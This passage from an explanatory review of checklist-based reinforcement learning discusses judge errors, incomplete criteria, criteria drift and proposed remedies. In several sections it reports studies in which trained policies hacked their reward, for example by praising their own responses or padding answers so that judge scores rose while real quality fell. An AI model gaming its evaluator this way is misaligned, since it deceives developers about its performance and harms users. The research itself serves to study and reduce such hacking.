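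The strong judge's rate may also overstate its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with experts' on 200 prompts, using a score out of 100 that averages how well a judge identifies passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both fields, as did the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So when the strong judge credits a criterion and the panel rejects it, an expert might agree with either. But the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, and the judges may perform differently on answers from a policy trained on one judge's scores.

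### What judges wrongly credit

Across the four runs, the training judges gave 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Share | Criterion for the deposit email | What the email contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Does it give the amount and the moving-out date? | Only the amount |
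| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | Does it say the flat was left undamaged? | "I returned the keys after the inspection" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Does it cite the lease's clause on deposits? | A general mention of the lease |

Crediting unstated content is more defensible than the other mistakes, because sensible readers fill gaps too. A landlord who reads that the tenant returned the keys after the inspection might well infer that the flat was fine. But if a policy gets full credit for hinting at a fact, training gives it no extra reward for stating it. In a medical answer, a knowledgeable judge may fill in a missing warning that the patient needed to read. In about half of the cases where unstated content got credit, the judge inferred the entire claim. In most of the others, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification, such as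 why a recommended test was necessary.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both judges and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that checking criteria with a language model has limits that don't depend on the particular judge. But their method may have made the mix look more uniform than it was, because they told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical form of each mistake, not its subject matter, and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose verdicts defined the mistakes.

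### Planted biases and self-praise

A judge may also have a taste for some feature that has nothing to do with the criteria. In ordinary training, several such tastes act at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy discovers one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary checklist score:

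$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

The bonus b is 1 if the response contains the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the response itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on both instruction following and health questions.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In those six, the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The two exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the fixed layout in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to learn that they raised the biased score.

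| Task | Planted feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
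| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, the benchmark for instructions, and 42.8 on HealthBench, the benchmark for health. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses. A ratio above 1 means that successful responses have the feature more often, so rewarding them also makes the feature more common. Within each task, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher.

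Self-praise took longest to appear in both tasks and did the most damage, leaving the policy well below the untrained model. A developer who stopped checking after 300 steps would have seen nothing wrong. The experiment shows that a constant bias can be enough to make a policy worse at the task while its reward rises. But six runs with one small model can't establish a general pattern, and a fixed bonus for a single feature is cruder than the biases of real judges.

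Self-praise also appeared when no one had deliberately rewarded it. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, He and colleagues found responses with sentences such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" In one example, a teacher asks for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model follows each joke with a note explaining which requirements it meets, then announces a revision and prints the jokes again. In another, the prompt allows only five exclamation marks in a party invitation, and the response becomes a long count of its own exclamation marks, with several rewrites.

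This commentary is useless to both readers, but it closely matches what a judge checks for. He et al. report that a judge fine-tuned on experts' verdicts was harder to mislead, and that their two fixed checklist items, against odd additions and unfinished endings, solved the problem. They support this with examples but don't give the share of responses affected.

### When the verdicts are right but the list is incomplete

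To test the effect of an incomplete list, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. When given the checklist, the panel of three models judged the trained model better on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the same panel judged the untrained model better on 78.4 percent.

In the comparison without a checklist, the panel members rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

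| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. It covered more of the subject, but it also contained more false claims and more material the panel rated as irrelevant. The ratings from all three models on the panel showed this pattern, so it doesn't come from one model's bias.

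The overall rating fell in all four runs. In medicine, with GPT-5.4 as the only rater, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The losses were much smaller with the strong judge, but even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the checklist.

### Why lists favour things to include

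Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the lists is the cause. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical checklists into presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something, and absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding something.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based, total | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
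| – facts and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| – safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| – style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence-based, total | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| – nothing false | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| – other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was on disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The policy became slightly worse at avoiding things.

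A request usually calls for fairly few things, so it is easier to list what a response should include than what it should avoid. Someone listing what a deposit email needs can stop after the amount, the dates, a deadline and a forwarding address. Someone listing everything it should avoid would have to foresee invented laws, invented lease clauses, empty threats, a wrong name and much else. Things to avoid are also harder to check. A judge can confirm that the email gives an amount by finding one phrase, but has to test every claim to confirm that none is false.

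The way people and models write the lists adds to the imbalance. RubricHub derives its lists from reference answers, which show what a good answer contains but not which mistakes a different answer might make. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria included penalties for specific faults, and absence-based criteria carry 22.5 percent of its weight.

One broad criterion, such as "contains no false legal claims", covers faults that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't count them. Suppose a checklist for the deposit email has nine things to include and this one thing to avoid, all with equal weight. An email that includes all nine and cites three invented laws scores 0.9, the same as if it had cited only one. An email with no false legal claims that leaves out two of the nine scores lower, at 0.8.

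Another result from Mahmoud and colleagues helps explain why the answers grew so long. When they gave the untrained model the medical checklist along with the prompt, the panel scored its answers 0.75. Without the checklist, the score was 0.25, and 450 steps of training with the weak judge never raised it above 0.38. The model could already write most of the content on the checklists but couldn't predict which content each one would include. A policy without access to the checklist can raise its score by covering everything that might be on it, which would produce long answers full of plausible material.

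### How strong is the link to presence-based criteria?

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. As training went on, answers that met more presence-based criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence-based criteria had no correlation with length. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers only with answers to the same prompt at eight points in training, because difficult prompts have both lower scores and more errors, which would otherwise have hidden the relation.

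Length and presence-based scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Absence-based scores barely changed, so they were unlikely to correlate with a steady rise in length. A proper test would be to train two policies on checklists that differ only in how much weight they give to things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend such experiments but haven't run them.

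Presence-based scores also showed almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong. The trained policy's answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims, not because each claim is more likely to be wrong. Acting on one of the extra errors can still harm a patient.

They ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They used larger policies only to repeat the test of judge errors, so the finding about incomplete lists comes only from a 7-billion-parameter model. A much stronger policy might be better at selecting what belongs in an answer, or might become better at predicting what the list contains.

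### Are judges without a checklist closer to the user?

The panel's preference for the untrained model is evidence of harm only if its judgment without a checklist is closer to what users want. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask any users. They checked the panel against human experts only on single criteria, not on which of two whole answers is better.

The instructions also favoured short, accurate answers. Panel members had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They scored correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. At the same error rate of one wrong claim in twenty, an answer with 20 claims gets a 5 and an answer with 60 gets a 3. Panel members also rated five named qualities before giving an overall rating, so their verdict is closer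 to HelpSteer's attribute ratings than to a free impression of the whole answer.

On the other hand, language models that compare whole responses usually favour longer ones, but here they strongly preferred the shorter answers. Conciseness scores also fell by almost three points on a seven-point scale. The instructions may have increased the gap, but an answer that is nearly three times as long and less relevant is probably worse for many of the people who asked.

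Judging whole responses may not prevent hacking either. In the experiment with planted biases, Wang and colleagues also tested their instruction-following policies on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses. The policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias, even though its IFBench score had fallen by eight points. Wang and colleagues suspect the Arena-Hard judge favored the same features the policy had learned to exploit.

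The two kinds of verdict may also agree more often when physicians write the list. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench with the same policy. Where both methods gave a clear winner, they agreed on 58.5 percent of prompts, compared with 27.8 percent for the automatically generated lists. Without a list, the panel still preferred the untrained model, but only on 57 percent of these prompts, and the average overall rating fell by just 0.24 points. Physicians may know better what matters in an answer, or the penalties in their lists may have helped. The prompts also differed, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

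The answers probably did get worse in some respects, especially in focus. But the 78.4 percent is how often models given one set of instructions chose the untrained model, not the share of users whom training made worse off. Blind comparisons by patients and doctors would come closer to measuring that share.

### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

Using a stronger judge is the remedy with the best evidence so far. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it cut the exploitation rate by more than half, and the loss in overall quality by more than half in medicine and about four fifths in science. A stronger judge costs more, and it can't penalize faults that the checklist leaves out.

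Developers who can't afford a strong judge could stop training before the policy gets worse. The difficulty is knowing when, because the weak judge's score keeps rising until the end. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

The policy π first writes a response o to prompt x with the checklist C in view. The formula then compares how likely the policy is to write o without the checklist and with it, and divides the gap by the number of tokens |o|. The result is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the checklist what it would write with it.

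Within each run, this gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. It therefore works well for detecting when a weak judge has stopped being useful. But its ideal is a response written to fit the checklist, so it can't show that the list is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the list, preferred the untrained model.

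### Changing what the policy can exploit

A policy can exploit a generic criterion more easily if the criterion carries the same reward at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore ignore a random share of each checklist at each step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent judge. Without dropout, the independent judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the policy eventually filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists until they reached the length limit.

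Dropping about half of the criteria raised the independent score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses instead lowered the medical score to 27.0, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

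Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If three criteria reward the same greeting and each has a one-in-two chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only one step out of eight. Dropping similar criteria together would remove the greeting's reward half the time, and in the experiments it improved the results further at every model size. However, Yang and colleagues ran each setting once, and both of their tests grade answers with checklists. Dropout also can't help with a fault that no criterion covers.

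*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese company Huawei, addresses judges that fill in content missing from a response. The policy is trained to answer questions about images. For a criterion with an exact answer, such as the time shown on a clock, one model extracts the answer from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For other criteria, a judge reads the response but doesn't see the image, so it can't find the answer in the image and credit the policy for it. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion.

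Across 15 benchmarks, this method scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than training that rewarded only the final answer. In separate checks, exact comparison and hiding information also reduced wrongly awarded credit. But the benchmark gains don't show how the method compares with ordinary checklist training, and exact comparison can't judge tone or relevance. For the deposit email, it could check the amount if the tenant had supplied one, but not whether the landlord would take offence.

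*AdvancedIF* offers some further support for strict scoring. Rewarding only responses that passed every item gave an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the fraction of items passed. He and colleagues suggest that fractional rewards reflect more of the judge's mistakes. But the benchmark counts only responses that pass every item, so it favours a policy trained with the strict reward.

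### Better criteria

These methods change how training uses a checklist without changing what it covers. *RubricArmor* argues for repairing the checklist's defects before training starts. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on criteria that separate the best responses from good ones. According to its theoretical analysis, over-optimization comes mainly from errors at the top of the scale, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Once a model writes only decent emails, criteria that separate decent emails from terrible ones are little help.

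The untrained model rarely produces excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues take examples from stronger models or from rewrites. An ordinary reward model trained on these examples might learn to reward the stronger model's style. A checklist is less likely to reward style, because it records what makes a response good, not how a particular model phrases it. Zhang and colleagues report that criteria based on diverse, high-quality responses substantially reduced over-optimization. Such criteria should help most with qualities on which strong responses differ. If all the strong responses avoid a fault, such as inventing a law, the checklist may never include a criterion for it, although a weaker policy could still make that mistake.

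Absence-based criteria address the problem of incomplete lists most directly, but there is the least evidence that they work. The two fixed items in *AdvancedIF* and RLCF's universal requirement seemed to stop obvious hacking, though neither project published scores for training without them. The medical lists in Mahmoud and colleagues' study already contained some absence-based criteria, but training with the strong judge didn't improve the policy's overall performance on them. These criteria carried less than a tenth of the weight, so they may have had too little influence.

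Giving prohibitions more weight can make answers too short, because the safest way to avoid false or irrelevant statements is to write very little. Answers became shorter when Wu and colleagues gave more weight to relevance in fine-grained RLHF. An email to a landlord that only asks for the deposit back breaks no prohibition, but it may leave out the forwarding address the landlord needs.

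## Can a list capture what the user meant but did not say?

A developer who has seen an email that cites an invented law, or one that lacks a forwarding address, can easily add a criterion for it. A sceptic will answer that by then the list has already failed. The sceptic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A checklist serves a user's intent only if meeting every item means that the user got what they wanted.
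2. Part of what users want is unstated, and it comes to mind only when a response violates it.
3. A list written beforehand will therefore miss part of what users want, so it can't fully serve their intent.

The deposit email seems to bear this out, since few tenants would think to specify that the laws in it must exist.

### Sadler on preset criteria

Teachers debated this question long before language models existed. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) examines how universities grade essays and other open-ended work against criteria announced in advance. In analytic grading, the teacher judges the work on each criterion and combines the results, usually with a weighted sum. In holistic grading, the teacher judges the work as a whole and gives reasons afterwards. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many works different grades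 even if teachers made no mistakes.

Sadler's main reason is that any list is a sample of the possible criteria. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection he had described earlier contained more than 50 and was still incomplete. Adding criteria doesn't solve the problem, because quality also depends on how they combine. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and any pair might affect quality in a way that the separate scores don't reflect. In an email to a landlord, a warm tone and a threat of legal action might each be reasonable, but together they can sound insincere. Sadler adds that some qualities may be impossible to put into words, although an experienced teacher recognises them.

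Teachers sometimes discover while grading that a work's quality depends on something their list of criteria leaves out. By announcing the criteria, they have implicitly agreed with students to use no others. They can ignore the discovery or adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. Sadler describes this adjustment as common, though teachers are reluctant to talk about it.

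He proposes a demanding test, under which a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that falls short on some criterion, or a mediocre one that is strong on all of them. A list for the deposit email could fail in both ways. A short email that cites an invented law can be strong on every item the tenant stated and still be bad. If the list also required a deadline, an excellent email to a landlord who always pays promptly might not include one.

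Sadler based his account on conversations with academics and on earlier research into judgment, and he didn't run an experiment comparing the two kinds of grade. He also excludes tasks where the criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a technical design that only has to be correct, efficient and robust. Part of his argument doesn't apply to training. A developer has no contract with the policy, which normally isn't given the list, and the developer can add a criterion whenever a new fault appears.

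### What an incomplete list costs in training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a response as acceptable if and only if it meets every item, which commits its method to the sceptic's first premise. But a reward can be useful without defining quality, as long as it pushes the policy in a good direction. A list that has no item about invented laws still trains the policy to ask for the money.

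Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, put a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. They assume that the true reward U is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, while the training reward R covers only those on the list. Their proof leads to this bound:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(U-R)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

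Here g_U is the change the true reward would make to the policy in one step, and g_R is the change the list makes. The square root on both sides of the second inequality measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The last term, ‖w_I‖₁, is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring minus signs. If those criteria carry little weight, a single training step using the list can't differ much from one using the true reward.

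Because the middle expression contains a variance, a missing criterion distorts training only when responses differ on it. Suppose that citing only real laws deserves a weight of 80. If no email cites an invented law, leaving out the criterion does not change the step. The missing part of the reward has a standard deviation of 24 if one email in ten cites an invented law, and 40 if half of them do. A gap in the list can therefore be harmless at the start of training but matter later, once the policy starts to produce the fault.

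The bound doesn't show that training on an incomplete list makes responses better. Small errors in the same direction add up over hundreds of steps, and the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained eventually won when judges used the list but lost when they didn't. The proof also assumes that quality is a sum of separate criteria, which Sadler denies. Even so, the first premise is too strong, because an incomplete list can serve part of what the user wants as long as the policy doesn't gain on the listed items by getting worse at the missing ones.

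### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed how developers arrive at criteria, which bears on whether people think of their unstated wants only when a response violates them. They built EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

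Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to name up to three well-known people or things for each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

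Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt longer sessions would change this, because participants were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced.

Adding a criterion after seeing a new fault fits the sceptic's second premise. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" fits it less well, because the participants may have lowered their standards to what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and it raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. In Shankar and colleagues' study, the researchers chose the task and only three participants changed the prompt, so some of the drift may have come from people working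 out what the task required. With nine volunteers and one main task, the study can't show how common drift is among ordinary users.

The same study also contains evidence against the sceptic. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that GPT-4's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted. They typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. A model that had read only the prompt could therefore predict much of what these people cared about.

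Something similar is probably true of the deposit email. If asked beforehand, the tenant would surely agree that the email should be polite and truthful, but wouldn't foresee that it might cite a fake, official-sounding act with a section number. The checklist item "Contains nothing false" covers this in principle, but the judge still has to notice that the act is fake. So the second premise holds better for specific faults than for the general wants behind them.

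A want may come to mind only when a response violates it, but that response could have been written for someone else. Someone who has read a thousand letters written by language models knows that they sometimes invent laws, and can write a criterion against this before the tenant asks for anything. A list written from the request alone will probably have gaps, but it may be possible to close them, and researchers have tried several ways of doing so.

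### Learning from earlier failures

A language model writes candidate-based checklists after reading sample responses of varying quality. This method applies the sceptic's premise by producing violations on purpose. The checklists can cover only the faults that occur in the samples and that the model recognises. If a sample email cites the invented act and the model mistakes the act for a real one, nothing will prompt the model to write a criterion against citing it.

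Experts can read the failures instead. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at the investment company Vanguard, where researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to rewrite questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites by whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained each grade. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the question's meaning and names. They checked a judge's scores on these criteria against the experts' grades before using them in training.

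Combining the judge's scores with an automatic measure of search quality improved two measures of retrieval by up to 6 and 6.7 percent over pass/fail rewards. Bansal and colleagues attribute the gain to finer distinctions between rewrites. With the combined reward, scores differed within 44 percent of the groups that GRPO compared, against 6.5 percent with the pass/fail reward. The gain therefore doesn't show that the experts contributed something unstated. The four criteria are also the same for every question, so they work like attribute ratings. The example does show that people can turn their reactions to about 100 outputs into criteria that a judge then applies to thousands of others.

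### Lists written by experts

An expert can list requirements that a user wouldn't know to ask for. HealthBench relies on criteria that physicians wrote for its medical conversations. A patient who asks about a headache may not know which symptoms call for urgent care, but would want an answer that mentions them.

In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, a model with a reference answer wrote lists that worked about as well as human-written ones. This suggests that a list's quality depends on access to expert knowledge, whether a person or a model writes it.

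*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines unstated requirements more directly. It tests research agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria. One person drafted each prompt and its list of criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made a final review. The project took more than 2,800 hours of human work, and no language model wrote any of the criteria. The writers were "experts" only in the sense that they had a strong background in science or technology and experience designing such tests. They knew the subjects they worked on but didn't have to be specialists in them.

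Sharma and colleagues assigned each criterion to one of six categories, including explicit requirements, which the prompt states, and implicit requirements, which "a well-informed person would expect, even if not directly asked". If the prompt asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, for example, a good answer also mentions side effects or costs. The final score combines all the categories, but the researchers also report failures for each category separately.

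The 2025 research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity scored 67.7, 66.4 and 56.6 percent respectively. Of all failures, 45 to 50 percent involved either implicit requirements or combining information from several sources. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently fail to infer unstated requirements.

Their measure doesn't quite support this, because it gives each category's share of all failures, not how often agents fail the criteria in that category. Implicit requirements are one of the two largest categories in the benchmark. If they made up 35 percent of the criteria and agents failed every category equally often, they would account for about 35 percent of the failures. Most of the failed implicit criteria were optional, meaning that a good answer should meet them but an adequate one can do without, so the agents may have been meeting most of the basic unstated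 needs and missing the finer ones.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how the wording of criteria affects the judge. They measured its agreement with human graders by an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts, which is 1 when the two always agree. Adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement on yes/no verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.72 and 0.76 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. Having a language model expand the criteria with qualifications and examples lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.56. Apparently the short examples helped convey what the writers had in mind, while the automatic expansion changed the criteria's meaning.

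### New criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues let the list grow as the policy changes. They start from lists written by people and add to them throughout training:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses, and a second model, the control, writes eight more. The control is either the model that training started from or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs and describes differences that the existing list doesn't cover.
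3. It turns those differences into new criteria with weights. It may not add criteria from its own knowledge that have no basis in either response.
4. After removing duplicates, about eight new criteria remain. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the responses on the old and new criteria together.

One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original list rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds the helpful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds a true but unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, but comparing them can reveal that the list should also reward the point about specificity and penalize the unnecessary remark.

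The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,500 everyday prompts, and separately on 1,864 science and mathematics problems. The table shows the results for everyday prompts. The first column of scores uses human-written lists for prompts that weren't in the training set.

| What the policy learned from | Human-written lists | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
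|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Overall score from a judge | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written lists | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus a universal requirement | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (control: starting model) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
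| The same, plus criteria from pairs (control: previous policy) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses did little or no better than criteria drawn from single responses on the human-written lists, but clearly better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses. This would be expected if comparing responses reveals qualities that the people who wrote the lists left out. But much of the improvement on AlpacaEval seems to come from longer responses. The largest gain there over training on human-written lists alone was 8.6 points before correcting for length and 3.5 points after.

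On the science and mathematics problems, adding criteria from pairs raised the score on human-written lists from 39.2 to at most 41.5, about the same gain as on everyday prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test, accuracy rose only from 36.2 percent with human-written lists alone to at most 38.1 percent, a difference of about four questions.

The new criteria address some faults that lists of things to include tend to miss. One requires a response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which would count against answers that mention everything a list might contain. Others concern evidence, practicality and how a response handles uncertainty.

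This method finds only differences between responses, so it misses an invented law if every sampled email cites one. Using the starting model as the control helps with faults that develop during training, such as self-praise, because the starting model's responses probably don't have them. The method also relies on o3-mini, not the users who wrote the prompts, to decide which differences matter and which response is better on each.

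Other projects also change the list during training. Motwani and colleagues did so for short fiction, adding one criterion at a time. DR Tulu, the Allen Institute for AI's 2025 research agent, learned from lists that changed along with the policy and included information from the policy's searches. Those searches could add expert knowledge that neither the user nor the original list supplied, such as the law on deposits where the tenant lives.

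### Lists fitted to one user

Fitting a list to one person might involve finding out what that person means by each criterion. In Shankar and colleagues' study of EvalGen, two participants had the same criterion, that outputs should contain no hashtags as entities. If a tweet said "#Nike", one didn't want Nike extracted at all, while the other wanted it extracted without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same Python function, which looked for the hash sign and so checked only what the second participant meant.

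General expertise could not have settled which reading was right, because each was right for the person who held it. The participants' grades could show which reading each person held, but EvalGen used grades only to choose among checks that GPT-4 had already written. If all of those checks followed the wrong reading, grading more outputs didn't help. Several participants wanted their grades and comments to guide the writing of new checks.

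Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that writes criteria automatically, on two tasks whose outputs they had graded themselves. The first task was writing product descriptions for an online shop. EvalGen, given criteria the researchers had selected and 16 graded outputs, caught 73 percent of the bad descriptions with four checks. SPADE, given all 100 grades, caught 49 percent with nine checks. Both wrongly rejected 39 percent of the good descriptions. The second task was extracting information from doctor-patient conversations. Both tools caught 33 percent of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the good ones, but EvalGen used fewer checks.

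Choosing the criteria by hand therefore helped on one task, but even there the checks rejected too many good outputs to be reliable. The nine practitioners were also divided on whether the checks matched their grades, giving an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

### The reply to the sceptic

The sceptic's argument counts against checklists only if another method captures unstated wants better. An overall score is also only indirect evidence of the user's intent. It records one reader's reaction, and Hosking and colleagues found that readers often miss factual errors in confident prose. Sadler lists further faults of holistic grading: an average essay gets a lower grade when it follows a run of excellent ones, knowledge of the student influences the grade, and graders become more lenient or severe as they go on. He notes that judgments on separate criteria probably share some of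 these faults. He concludes only that holistic grading deserves another look, partly because no independent measure can show which kind of grade is closer to the truth.

People can also read a written criterion and correct it. The participant who didn't want Nike extracted could look at the code, see that it only searched for a hash sign, and say what was wrong. With only an overall score of 5, there is no written criterion to correct. But someone has to read the criteria, and while a developer can read four checks for one product, they can't read the checklists for 130,000 instructions. Participants also trusted prompts for a judge less than code because they found the prompts harder to edit, and checking for unstated wants such as tone usually requires a judge.

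A checklist can also include a catch-all item, such as RLCF's universal requirement that the response address the request directly and in a suitable tone. Rezaei and colleagues tested this item by adding it to human-written lists. For everyday prompts, it lowered the score on human-written lists from 61.0 to 59.4. It raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.0 to 30.3 and the Arena-Hard win rate from 52.4 to 53.8. This pattern makes sense because the item discourages excess material, which can earn credit on a list of things to include. The differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

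Anyone who adds a catch-all item concedes to the sceptic at least that the specific items are incomplete. If the item were "Is this what the user wanted?", the list would define an acceptable response perfectly, but only because of that one question. Sadler makes a related objection to grading sheets with a line for "overall assessment". That line covers qualities already scored under the other criteria, so the total counts them twice.

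The concession matters little if nobody claims that the specific items are enough. A judge who has just checked whether the email asks for the deposit and how long it is may give a better overall verdict than one who starts from a general impression. How much overall judgment comes back depends on the weight of the universal requirement. In the earlier example of an email of at most 100 words, that weight was 100 out of 340, so lowering the requirement's score from 90 to 50 lowered the overall score by about 12 points. If failing the requirement instead reduced the whole score to zero, it would override every specific item.

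However, a catch-all item doesn't help when the judge doesn't recognise the fault, such as when the judge mistakes an invented law for a real one.

### Three kinds of unstated want

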